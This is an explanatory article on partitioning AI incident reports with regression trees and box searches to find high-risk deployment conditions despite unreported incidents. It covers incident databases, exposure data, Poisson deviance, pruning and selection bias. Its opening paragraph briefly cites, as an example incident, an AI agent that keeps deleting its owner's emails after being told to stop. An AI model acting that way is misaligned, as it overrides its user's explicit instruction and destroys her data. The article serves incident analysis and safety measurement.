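# Partitioning AI incident reports to find high-risk conditions when many incidents go unreported

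## Incidents, reports and exposure

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Examples include a robotaxi injuring a cyclist, a lawyer filing a brief that cites rulings a chatbot invented, and an AI agent that keeps deleting its owner's emails after she tells it to stop. Regulators, international bodies and volunteer groups collect reports of such events. People who run or oversee AI systems use these collections to find out whether a few ways of using a system produce most of its failures, and if so, which ones. A company could then restrict one risky set-up and leave the rest alone.

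One family of methods looks for high-risk conditions by dividing the data according to how the system was used, such as whether it had internet access, whether a person approved its actions, and who operated it, until the groups with the most failures are separated from the rest. The regression tree is the best-known example. All these methods rely on reports, though, and many incidents go unreported. They can therefore pick out conditions under which people report well and miss those under which systems fail often.

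### Terms

Here, an *incident* is the event itself, whether or not anyone recorded it. A *report* is a record of that event in a database, filing or disclosure. An incident may have no reports, one report or dozens.

Organizations that collect incident reports define "incident" differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025; their own working definition includes harm and near misses. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, accept a near miss only if something outside the system averted the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power therefore qualifies, while one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't. Two factories with equally erratic robots can thus have different incident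 records, and if an analyst divides the data by type of safeguard, the differences between groups will partly reflect the editors' rule.

A *deployment condition* is a recorded feature of how, where or by whom a system operates. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles driven or agent runs. The *incident rate*, written λ, is the number of incidents divided by exposure, so 12 incidents in 1,000 runs give λ = 0.012 per run. The *reporting probability*, written π, is the chance that an incident appears in the data if it happens. Analysts seldom know π, but it can sometimes be estimated. For collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, a study that Wei and Heim cite put the reported share at 91%.

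A region of the data is a combination of deployment conditions, and its *coverage* is the share of all incidents that fall in it. An analyst who has only reports can compute only the share of reports that fall in the region. The two shares are equal exactly when the reporting rate π is the same inside the region as outside it.

### What "most incidents happen here" can mean

A hypothetical company runs an AI agent 100,000 times in a year and records all 200 incidents that occur, an average of 2 per 1,000 runs.

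| Set-up | Runs | Incidents | Coverage | Incidents per 1,000 runs | Expected at the average rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access | 80,000 | 112 | 56% | 1.4 | 160 | −48 |
| Internet access, a person approves actions | 19,000 | 76 | 38% | 4 | 38 | +38 |
| Internet access, no approval | 1,000 | 12 | 6% | 12 | 2 | +10 |

Most incidents happen offline because most runs are offline. Runs with internet access and no approval have the highest incident rate, more than eight times that of offline runs, but there are so few of them that lowering their rate to the average would have prevented only 10 incidents. Doing the same for runs with internet access and approval would have prevented 38, so this is the group where incidents most exceed the number expected from exposure.

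Counts are useful for staffing an incident team, rates for deciding whether to permit a set-up, and the excess for choosing a single fix to fund. A *high-rate region* is a combination of conditions whose incident rate is well above that of the rest. A search for such regions compares rates, but the share of incidents a region covers also matters. Here the two internet set-ups together account for 44% of incidents on 20% of runs, so they are a more useful finding than the extreme 1% alone.

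Unlike users of public data, the company in the example knows how many runs each set-up had and has a complete count of incidents. Someone with only a list of reports sees an incomplete version of the incidents column, and might well conclude that offline use is the problem.

### What the main sources record

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, contains reports and "incident IDs". A report is a source document, usually a news article, with its own title, author, date and text. An incident ID is the editors' short account of one event, and they attach every report about the event to it. According to Atherton and McGregor, its fields include a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The data for a tree should have one row per incident ID, because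 one row per report would count a much-publicised event many times.

Volunteers supply most of the material in the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in what they happen to read. The database held 1,460 incidents at the time of writing, in spring 2026. On 21 September 2026, the highest incident number on its front page was 1697 and the highest report number was 7977. These are not exact totals, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

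The database's contents also depend on what its editors choose to research. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incident IDs added to the database between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backward through the local press. A tree that split this batch by country would immediately separate out Kosovo, but Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The date an incident was added is also a poor guide to when it happened, since the same batch includes an investment scam dated January 2020.

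The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on public submissions that curators filter. It includes controversies as well as incidents, so an entry does not necessarily describe a harmful event. AIAAIC publishes the repository as a spreadsheet, and in July 2024 reserved the data on impacts for premium members.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects AI incidents from the news automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those on the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related clusters into incidents, "hazards" (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in the country, industry, harm type, severity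 and affected groups from three leading articles. The system gathers articles for four days, and later coverage of the same event is likely to become a separate entry.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is large, but not every entry is a distinct event. Mengesha and colleagues reported that it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, and by early December it listed about 19,533 in total. One entry from 1 December is a forecast, a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI might cause asset prices to collapse. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns.

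US crash reports come from companies rather than the press. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first ordered companies to file them in June 2021. The latest version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with either an automated driving system (ADS), which does the driving itself, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash only if it receives notice of it. Each row of the data is one company's report on one crash, so NHTSA cautions that some totals in its charts exceed the number of crashes. A company may also file several versions of a report, in which case NHTSA uses the latest.

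The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a comparable file for medical devices, known as MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices. Hospitals have narrower duties, and clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. Each row includes the device, its maker, the type of event and a written account. To study only devices that contain AI, an analyst must first identify them by name or product code.

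Few of the conditions that matter most to a deployer have their own database field. The standard fields of an AIID incident cover who built the system, who ran it and whom it harmed, but not whether it had internet access or whether a person approved its actions. An analyst has to read the text to find those conditions, or have a language model do it. A tracker at MIT uses a language model to add labels for intent, timing, purpose and severity to the AIID's records.

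### The denominator problem

None of these five collections includes exposure data. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this gap the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He argues that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or twice as many systems may be in use, and the count alone cannot show which of these happened.

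Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an article on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. But the OECD notes on its monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. News coverage is a poor measure of how much AI is used, but the example shows that changing the denominator can reverse a trend.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged users or failed to discourage them in American conversations about suicide or self-harm. Matching AIID entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, and the estimated number of all such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. The estimated rate of harm therefore fell from 60% to about 33% while the count of entries rose sixfold. These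 estimates are rough because they extrapolate OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot on the market, and the paper's own simulation gave only a 59% chance that exposure had grown while the rate had fallen. I would not rely on the numbers, but they illustrate how incident reports can rise while the rate of harm falls.

Exposure data are scarce because journalists and volunteers see incidents but not uneventful use, and the companies that could count uses rarely publish the figures. Santoro points out that nearly every large American employer uses software to screen job applicants, but neither employers nor vendors disclose how many decisions it shapes. Often there is also no agreed unit of exposure. For a hospital, Santoro considers counting every model output, every clinical decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system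 is active. A single stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same harms would yield very different rates depending on the unit. Air travel has a settled unit, the passenger mile, which lets the AI Incident Database cite an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

Santoro is too generous to the public data in treating self-driving vehicles as the one AI field where the problem largely does not exist. When NHTSA first released crash reports in 2022, it stated that manufacturers held the figures on vehicles and miles and did not report them to the agency, so the data could not support comparisons between manufacturers. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) was still asking the agency to require standardised reporting of miles travelled. Some companies announce their mileage voluntarily, which helps with an overall rate.

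A partition requires exposure data for every combination of conditions it might separate, not just the total exposure used to calculate an overall rate. Five yes-or-no conditions already make 32 combinations. A robotaxi company's total mileage, for example, doesn't show how many miles its cars drove at night in the rain. The company's own logs might record this, so an operator can often run an analysis that is impossible for outsiders.

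### Four kinds of missing information

*Censored reporting* here means any process that keeps incidents out of the data or hides their details. This is broader than the statistical meaning of "censoring", and it covers four situations that need different treatment.

Strictly, *censoring* means that the analyst knows an event happened but knows some value only within limits. When AIID editors cannot establish when an incident occurred, they may use the date of a filing or, as a last resort, of publication, so the true date is on or before the recorded one. Counts can also be censored, because some entries summarise whole patterns of behaviour. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

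*Truncation* means that events below some limit never appear in the data, and the data don't show how many there were. The usual cause is a *reporting threshold*, a severity or type of event below which nobody requires or makes a report. Under the rules that NHTSA described in 2022, a Level 2 crash was reportable if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, led to a tow-away or involved a vulnerable road user. A crash that only scraped a bumper met none of these conditions. A tree grown on such data therefore describes only serious crashes. Because the agency has amended the order, a change in the counts over time may also reflect the new rules.

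*Thinning* removes each incident at random with some probability, here 1 − π, even if it is as serious as those that remain. For example, a crash may meet every reporting criterion and still go unreported because the manufacturer never hears of it. Thinning at a constant probability shrinks all the counts in proportion, but unequal thinning can change which group looks worst. Unequal thinning is likely in crash data. NHTSA observed in 2022 that companies whose cars transmit data automatically could report faster and more fully, while others depended on sources such as customer complaints. A split by manufacturer might therefore separate connected cars from unconnected ones. In *selective disclosure*, a party that knows of an incident chooses to withhold or delay its report, or to make it vague. This also removes incidents, but the choice may depend on the features that the analyst wants to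 study.

*Missing fields* are gaps in a report that exists. One set of labels at the AI Incident Database records whether harm occurred or was narrowly avoided, and it marks 44 incidents as "unclear/unknown", 41 as harm and 15 as near misses. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable, so better editing would not fill every gap. An incident with a blank field still counts towards the total, but a tree that splits on that field needs a rule for which side to put the incident on. An analyst can at least count the blanks, unlike truncated and thinned incidents.

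## How a regression tree finds high-rate conditions

A regression tree divides data in two by the value of one variable, divides each part in two again, and continues until another division would improve the fit too little. Each division is a *split*, and each group that remains at the end is a *leaf*. With incident data, the variables are deployment conditions, and each leaf gets one incident rate. The output is a short list of combinations of conditions with their incident rates, which an engineer can read without knowing much statistics.

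The standard version, usually called CART, comes from the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees* by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. *Recursive Partitioning and Regression Trees* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2026) describes the current release of rpart, a free program that implements most of the book. In an earlier guide, *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, Therneau and Atkinson (2019) explain how they extended the method to event rates. Their motivating example is hip fractures in US counties. Each county has a number of fractures among older people, a population, and features such as the number of days below freezing. Incident data have the same form, with runs or miles in place of population.

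### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers, A and B, each run an AI agent 100,000 times. Some set-ups are open, so the agent has internet access, and the others are closed. In some set-ups, a person approves the agent's actions. For both developers, the true incident rate is 8 per thousand runs in open set-ups where nobody approves the agent's actions, and 1 per thousand in all others.

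| Set-up | Runs per developer (thousands) | Runs, A and B (thousands) | Incidents, A and B | Incidents per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no approval | 10 | 20 | 160 | 8 |
| Open, approval | 20 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Closed, no approval | 30 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Closed, approval | 40 | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 200 | 340 | 1.7 |

In this example, every incident is recorded and the counts equal their expected values, though real counts would scatter around them. The analyst knows each run's three conditions but not the true rates, and wants the tree to find the combination of conditions in the first row of the table.

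### Choosing the first split

Each row *i* of the data has a count of incidents, cᵢ, and an exposure, tᵢ. Here there are eight rows, one for each set-up and developer. The algorithm begins with all the data in one group and computes its rate:

λ̂ = Σcᵢ / Σtᵢ = 340 / 200 = 1.7 per thousand runs.

If that rate applied everywhere, row *i* would have λ̂tᵢ incidents. The *Poisson deviance* measures how far the actual counts are from those expected ones. Its name comes from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events that occur at a constant rate:

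D = 2 Σ [ cᵢ ln(cᵢ / λ̂tᵢ) − (cᵢ − λ̂tᵢ) ]

The deviance is zero if every row's count equals its expected count, and it grows as the rows depart from a common rate. A row with no incidents would require the logarithm of zero, so analysts take 0 · ln 0 as 0, a convention that *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) states for insurance claims. Insurers, like AI analysts, have to account for unequal exposure, because some customers hold a policy for a month and others for a year. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) does this in the same way, by multiplying the predicted rate by the exposure before comparing the result with the count.

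A candidate split divides the group into a left and a right part, each with its own rate. The gain is the deviance of the whole group minus the deviances of the two parts. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

gain = 2 [ C_L ln(λ̂_L / λ̂) + C_R ln(λ̂_R / λ̂) ],

where C_L and C_R are the total incidents on each side. Therneau and Atkinson write the deviance without the leading 2, but the gains that rpart prints include it.

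With internet access open, there are 200 incidents in 60,000 runs, or 3.33 per thousand. With it closed, there are 140 in 140,000, or 1 per thousand. The gain from this split is 2 [200 ln(3.33/1.7) + 140 ln(1/1.7)] = 120.8. Splitting by approval gives rates of 2.75 per thousand without approval and 1 with it, for a gain of 84.3. Splitting by developer gives a gain of zero, because the two developers have 170 incidents each in the same number of runs. The algorithm therefore splits on internet access, which has the largest gain.

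The gain is also the likelihood-ratio statistic for a difference between two Poisson rates. If an analyst fixed a split in advance and the condition made no difference, the gain would average about 1. A search over many splits picks the largest gain, which tends to be larger than that even when no condition makes a difference, so the winning split needs a stricter test.

Leaving out the exposures changes the tree a great deal. rpart also accepts counts alone, but it then treats all rows as equally exposed. With these eight rows, the tree would split first on approval, with a gain of 29.9 against 10.6 for internet access. Among the approved runs, it would then show closed set-ups as twice as dangerous as open ones, only because they had twice as many runs. *Poisson Recursive Partitioning and Regression Trees with Exposures* documents a small add-on to rpart that keeps each exposure with its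 count when other software resamples the data.

### Growing the rest of the tree

The algorithm now treats each side as a new dataset and repeats the search. On the open side, splitting by approval separates 160 incidents in 20,000 runs from 40 in 40,000, and the gain is 183.8. On the closed side, every set-up has a rate of 1, so no split gains anything. The tree ends with three leaves:

- open without approval, 8 per thousand
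- open with approval, 1 per thousand
- closed, 1 per thousand

The second gain is larger than the first, so the order of splits is a poor guide to their importance. Internet access came first because it reduced deviance slightly more on its own, but the high rate occurs where the two conditions combine. If the algorithm had split on approval first, it would have gained 84.3 from that split and 220.3 from then splitting the unapproved runs on internet access. Both trees remove the same total deviance, 304.6, and have the same high-rate leaf. With real, noisy counts, a few extra incidents could swap the two splits, so analysts should compare the regions that trees find rather than their shapes.

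This procedure is *greedy*, meaning that it makes the best available split at each step without accounting for later splits. Therneau and Atkinson note that rules that look ahead require a great deal of computation.

An rpart tree stops growing when groups reach a minimum size or no split improves the fit. For rates, a minimum number of rows gives little protection, because a leaf can contain many rows but hardly any incidents. A minimum exposure per leaf is more useful, as is a minimum number of incidents expected at the overall rate.

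When a case has no value for the field used in a split, rpart uses a *surrogate split*, which sorts the case by another field that usually sends cases the same way. In Therneau and Atkinson's data on 146 prostate cancer patients, the first split is on tumour grade, and a split on a second grading scale sends 126 of them the same way. GUIDE, another tree program, can treat "missing" as a value. Loh, He and Man (2014), in *A regression tree approach to identifying subgroups with differential treatment effects*, add a group for missing values to their tests and allow a split to send it either way. Treating "missing" as a value can produce badly wrong incident rates. Suppose a company's logs show whether a person approved each run, but half of its incident reports leave that field blank. The "missing" group then has incidents but no exposure, so its apparent rate is infinite. The analyst has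 to fill in the field from the logs or spread those incidents across the known values.

### Pruning

CART grows a tree that is too large and then cuts it back, because stopping at the first small gain can miss a larger one further down. In the example, a rule that stops when no split gains more than 150 would stop the tree at the root, where the best split, on internet access, gains only 120.8. The tree would never reach the later split that gains 183.8.

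*Cost-complexity pruning* charges a price α for each leaf. For a tree T with |T| leaves and total deviance R(T), the cost is

R_α(T) = R(T) + α|T|.

For each α, the method keeps the subtree with the lowest total of deviance plus α per leaf. The three-leaf tree in the example has no deviance left, so its total is 3α. The total for the undivided data is 304.6 + α. The three-leaf tree has the lower total until α reaches 152.3, and above that pruning removes every split. The tree that splits only on internet access has a total of 183.8 + 2α, which is never the lowest of the three. When α is 150, pruning keeps the high-rate leaf that the stopping rule missed.

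Cross-validation chooses α. The usual procedure divides the rows at random into ten parts. For each part, it grows a tree on the other nine, prunes it at each of several values of α, and measures the deviance of the pruned tree's predictions for the part left out. It then selects the α with the lowest total deviance. The totals are often nearly equal over a range of α, so which one is lowest is a matter of chance. Many analysts therefore use the *one-standard-error rule* and take the simplest tree whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. GUIDE's default is half a standard error, which permits somewhat larger trees.

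The layout of the data changes α but not the gain from a given split. By default, rpart sets α to 1% of the root deviance. In the eight-row layout, the root deviance is 304.6, so α is about 3, and the gain from a meaningless yes-or-no condition would exceed that by chance about 8% of the time. With one row per run, and no run with more than one incident, the root deviance rises to about 4,336 and α to 43 for the same agents and incidents. Ten-fold cross-validation also needs many more than eight rows, so one row per run, or per set-up and week, is the better choice.

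Therneau and Atkinson report that cross-validation in their own program "does not work very well" for Poisson trees and quite often selects the tree with no splits, perhaps because of how deviance behaves in leaves with very few events. A cross-validated tree with no splits is therefore weak evidence that incidents are evenly spread. The evidence is especially weak for AI incidents, which are rare in most logs.

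### Rates in small leaves

If a leaf contains only one incident, its estimated rate is zero when cross-validation leaves out the row with that incident. A rate of zero makes the omitted incident impossible, so its deviance is infinite. Such leaves are common because the method deliberately grows the tree too far.

rpart avoids zeros by pulling each leaf's rate towards the overall rate. It assumes that the true leaf rates vary around the overall rate according to a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers, and the user sets k, the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean. The estimate for a leaf is

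λ̂_k = (a + Σcᵢ) / (b + Σtᵢ), with a = 1/k² and b = a/λ̂.

With the default k = 1, this amounts to adding one imaginary incident to each leaf, along with the number of runs in which one incident would be expected, which is 588 at 1.7 per thousand. The estimated rate for the large high-rate leaf falls only slightly, from 8 to 7.8 per thousand. A leaf with 4 incidents in 500 runs also has a raw rate of 8, but its estimate falls to 4.6. The estimate for a leaf with no incidents in 500 runs rises from 0 to 0.9.

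Ranking leaves by raw rate tends to put tiny leaves at both ends of the list, and shrinkage reduces that tendency. Therneau and Atkinson say they have too little experience to know whether 1 is a good default for k. An analyst can try several values and distrust any leaf whose rank changes with k.

### Ranking the leaves

To see how concentrated incidents are, the analyst sorts the leaves from the highest rate to the lowest and adds up their exposure and incidents. For the invented example:

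| Leaf | Incidents per 1,000 runs | Cumulative share of exposure | Cumulative share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no approval | 8 | 10% | 47% |
| Open, approval | 1 | 30% | 59% |
| Closed | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The first leaf has 10% of the exposure but 47% of the incidents. If adding approval to runs in that leaf brought their rate down to 1 per thousand, it would prevent 140 of the 340 incidents. The other two leaves have equal rates, so there is nothing further to target. The tree separates them because it had to split on internet access to reach the high-rate combination. An analyst can merge them and report one region and its complement.

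The shares should come from data not used to grow the tree, such as the following quarter's logs. The algorithm chose the top leaf because its rate was high, and part of a high observed rate is usually luck.

Therneau and Atkinson's example has a similar concentration in real data. It comes from an experiment on mounting components on circuit boards, with a count of solder skips for each of 720 observations. The tree has five leaves, and the one with the highest rate combines a small clearance around the mounting pad, two of the solder mask types, and a thin layer of solder. It contains 8% of the observations (60) and 42% of the skips (1,486 of 3,575). Every observation had a visual inspection, so uneven reporting is unlikely to explain the concentration.

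Even with complete data, the conditions that define a leaf may not cause its rate. Loh (2008), in *Regression by Parts*, grew a GUIDE tree on American crash tests and found the lowest average head-injury score in the leaf with the highest vehicle speeds. The fast tests used deformable barriers more often, and many involved newer cars with airbags, so the low scores don't mean that speed protects people. Similarly, a company that requires approval mainly for dangerous agent jobs may find a higher incident rate in its approved runs, even if approval prevents many incidents.

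### Conditions with many values

CART's search favours conditions that offer many possible splits. An ordered variable with k values allows k − 1 splits, and a categorical one allows 2^(k−1) − 1, so approval, with two values, offers one split, while developer, with 20, offers 524,287. If the 20 developers had equal exposure and identical true rates, the best split would still gain about 12 by chance, on a rough calculation, compared with about 1 for a meaningless yes-or-no condition. Incident databases contain many categorical fields with many values, including developer, country, industry and product.

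Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis (2004), in *Unbiased recursive partitioning*, argue that exhaustive search overfits and also favors variables with many possible splits or many missing values. Pruning deals with the overfitting, they argue, but the bias toward those variables still distorts how people interpret the tree.

Their remedy, the *conditional inference tree*, separates the choice of variable from the choice of split. At each group, it tests whether the outcome is independent of each condition, accounting for the number of values the condition can take. It then splits on the condition with the strongest evidence of association. The tree uses this significance test, rather than a penalty per leaf, to decide when to stop. As Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik describe it, splitting stops when the test fails to reject independence between the outcome and all the conditions at a level set in advance,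 such as 5%.

GUIDE takes a similar approach with simpler tests. *Regression trees with unbiased variable selection and interaction detection* (Loh, 2002) introduced it to remove the bias in variable selection. GUIDE fits a model to the group and marks each row as above or below the model's prediction. It cuts numerical conditions into four ranges, then tabulates the marks against each condition's values and computes a chi-squared test of association. It chooses the condition with the smallest p-value and only then looks for the best split on it. GUIDE can also account for exposure, since the *GUIDE manual* (Loh) includes a Poisson tree with an offset, a fixed term that makes the expected count proportional to exposure.

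Loh and colleagues checked for bias in a simulation where neither of two variables was related to the outcome, so a fair method would choose each half the time. They ran it 2,500 times with different types of variable. Two established methods for finding subgroups in medical trials chose the variable with more splits more often, and two others chose the one with fewer more often. Two of the three GUIDE methods had selection rates within simulation error of one half throughout, and the third deviated slightly in one case. Loh and colleagues developed GUIDE themselves, but the test is easy to repeat on incident data by shuffling the incident counts among rows with equal exposure and checking which fields the tree still selects.

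### Combinations that a greedy search misses

The invented example is easy for CART because the dangerous combination raises the average rate for each of its two conditions. CART can miss combinations that don't do this. Suppose version 1 of an agent on Linux and version 2 on Windows each have 7 incidents per thousand runs, while the other two pairings have 1. If all four pairings have the same number of runs, each version and each operating system averages 4. No first split improves the fit, so a greedy tree stops at the root and predicts a rate of 4 for every pairing.

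In *Bayesian CART models for insurance claims frequency*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2023) simulated 5,000 observations with this kind of pattern, with rates of 1 and 7, and argued that ordinary CART could not find the correct partition. Their alternative searches over whole trees. It starts from one tree and repeatedly proposes a random change, which can add, remove or alter a split, or swap two. It accepts or rejects each change based on how well the new tree fits the data and on a prior that favours small trees. Because it can revise early splits, it recovered the four regions. The search tends to get stuck near one tree, so they restart it many times.

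GUIDE guards against this with less computation by testing pairs of conditions as well as single ones. In the Linux and Windows case, neither condition would show an association when tested alone, but the pair would show a strong one, and GUIDE would split on one of the two. The analyst can also add a combined field, such as version and operating system together, if only a few pairs are worth checking.

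### Clustered counts and many zeros

Poisson deviance assumes that incidents occur independently, but AI incidents often cluster. One faulty update can cause fifty failures in an afternoon. The gain is proportional to the counts, so clusters inflate it. If the 340 incidents in the example had come in clusters of five, there would be only 68 independent events, and the first split's true gain would be about 24 rather than 120.8. That would still be convincing, but the same clustering would also inflate a true gain of 2 to 10.

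Insurance claims have the same problem, so *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024) tries the negative binomial distribution as well as the Poisson. The negative binomial has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean, so a burst of incidents in one week is less surprising and the tree needs more evidence to make a split. Zhang and colleagues built negative binomial trees, and also zero-inflated Poisson trees, which assume that some rows could not have had an event, such as the row for an agent that a customer installed but never used.

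These models help, but they don't identify the clusters. If the records show that fifty failures had one cause, it is better to count them as one event with fifty consequences. A zero-inflated model also can't distinguish a deployment where nothing could go wrong from one where nobody kept records.

### Models inside the leaves, and forests

An analyst who already knows that one condition matters can use a *model-based tree* to find what else does. This kind of tree fits a small regression in each leaf instead of a single rate. For agents, each leaf might have its own relationship between task length and the incident rate. CRAN's *A Laboratory for Recursive Partytioning*, the entry for a free software package, describes a function, `mob`, that fits such models and chooses splits by testing whether their parameters are stable across the data. The function can fit a Poisson regression with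 exposure as an offset, so it is a convenient way to combine exposure with a formal test for each split.

Loh used a model-based tree on more than two million Swedish car insurance policies from 1977. The data gave a count of claims and the total insured time for each combination of mileage, bonus class, zone and make of car, which is the form incident analysts need. Only 23 of the 2,205 possible combinations were empty. An earlier group had judged a single multiplicative model to be fairly good and anything better too complicated to administer. Loh's tree had four leaves, with claim rates from 0.036 to 0.107, and its estimated prediction deviance was about 25% lower. But each leaf has a long list of coefficients, so the tree is harder to turn into a rule about which deployments to restrict.

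A single tree is also unstable. Zhang and colleagues note that small changes in the data can produce a very different one. A *random forest* averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data, and usually predicts better. It doesn't give a short list of regions, so it works best as a check on the tree. The analyst computes the forest's average predicted rate in each set-up and compares it with the tree's. If the forest predicts 5 per thousand in a set-up where the tree predicts 1, the tree has probably merged two groups that differ. Agreement is less informative, because both use the same records, with the same gaps.

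### Trees fitted to reports alone

Many analysts who lack exposure data fit a *classification tree*, which predicts a category, to the reports alone. They use severity as the outcome and look for conditions under which a large share of incidents is severe. The tree estimates the probability that an incident is severe, given that it happened and someone reported it, but not how often incidents happen.

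A tree fitted to severity can rank conditions in the opposite order from one fitted to incident rates. Suppose that in the invented example 10% of incidents are severe in open set-ups without approval and 40% are severe elsewhere. A severity tree would mark open set-ups without approval as the mildest group, and a company that relied on it would leave them alone. Yet they have 16 severe incidents in 20,000 runs, or 0.8 per thousand, which is twice the rate elsewhere (72 in 180,000, or 0.4 per thousand).

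Road safety researchers have built many trees of this kind. Moeinaddini, Pourmoradnasseri and colleagues (2023) studied injuries on curves in *Exploring Machine Learning Techniques to Identify Important Factors Leading to Injury*, using American police reports on 94,718 vehicles in crashes. Among vehicles with a known injury status, about 47% of those on curves had an injury, against 33% on straight roads. These figures suggest that crashes on curves are more severe, but the data don't include road mileage, so we can't tell from them whether curves have more crashes per mile. The team restricted the sample and removed incomplete records, which left only 740 cases for the final model, so their tree also describes the crashes that police documented well.

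Adding the uneventful runs and labelling each run "incident" or "no incident" does account for exposure, but a tree that minimises wrong classifications is still a poor choice for rare events. If one group of runs has 8 incidents per thousand and another has 1, the best guess for any single run in either group is "no incident", so the split between them corrects no errors and pruning removes it. Therneau and Atkinson show the same effect in their cancer data, where two groups had progression rates of 5% and 33%. The classification tree discarded the split between them because it predicted "no progression" for both, while a regression tree on the same data kept it.

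Severity trees are useful alongside a rate tree. Insurers routinely model claim frequency and severity separately and multiply the two, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, assumes that they are independent. An AI company with logs can do the same for each set-up. For open runs without approval, 8 incidents per thousand runs times a 10% chance that an incident is severe gives 0.8 severe incidents per thousand runs, a rate that the severity tree alone would not show.

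## Direct searches for high-rate regions, and tests against chance

A regression tree puts every run in a leaf, including the many runs that are of no concern. An analyst who only wants to know where incidents are most frequent can search for that region directly. Statisticians call this bump hunting, epidemiologists use scan statistics, and machine-learning engineers look for "slices". The methods differ mainly in how they score a region, and the choice of score can change which region ranks highest. All of them can return a worst region even when the underlying incident rate is the same everywhere, so the result needs a test against chance.

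### PRIM

Friedman and Fisher (1999), in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*, introduced the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains all the data and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side. For a numerical condition such as task length, the slice is the lowest or highest few percent of values. PRIM tries every available slice, removes the one that leaves the highest average in the box, and repeats this *peeling* until the box reaches a minimum size. With incident data, the quantity to maximise after removing slice b from box B is the rate in what remains:

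rate(B without b) = Σcᵢ / Σtᵢ, summed over the rows still in the box.

Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART*, use the same ratio for deaths per unit of follow-up time.

The method is "patient" because each peel removes only a small slice, usually 5% to 10% of the data in the box. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) gives the number of peels L as the solution of (1 − α)^L = β, where α is the share removed by each peel and β is the share of the data left at the end. Reaching 10% of the data takes about 45 peels at 5% each, compared with three or four splits for a tree that halves the data each time. A poor early peel therefore does little harm compared with a poor early split, which can cut the high-rate region in two.

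Peeling can still cut too far, so PRIM follows it with *pasting*, which adds thin slices back as long as the average in the box does not fall. *REDS* (2019) left out this step and found that the omission made no significant difference to the results. To look for a second region, the analyst removes the data in the first box and starts again, which is called *covering*.

PRIM produces a sequence of boxes, and the analyst has to choose one. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, describe the choice as a trade-off between coverage and *density*, the share of cases in the box that are of interest. For a region R with C_R of the C incidents and T_R of the T runs,

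coverage = C_R / C, density = C_R / T_R.

Density is thus the incident rate. In the two-developer example, the box starts with 100% coverage and 1.7 incidents per thousand runs. The first peel removes the closed runs, leaving 59% coverage and a rate of 3.33. The second removes the approved runs, leaving 47% coverage and a rate of 8. Removing one developer then would halve the coverage without raising the rate.

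PRIM normally removes a small share of the runs with each peel, but a yes-or-no condition can't be divided that finely, so the first peel here removed 70% of them. Many deployment conditions are yes-or-no, and PRIM is most useful when the logs also contain numerical ones, such as task length or the time since a person last checked the agent.

### When a box search beats a tree

Ott and Hapfelmeier compared PRIM with CART on simulated data. Each dataset had at least 250 observations and six numerical variables, two of which defined one or two boxes with a higher average outcome. They repeated each setting 250 times.

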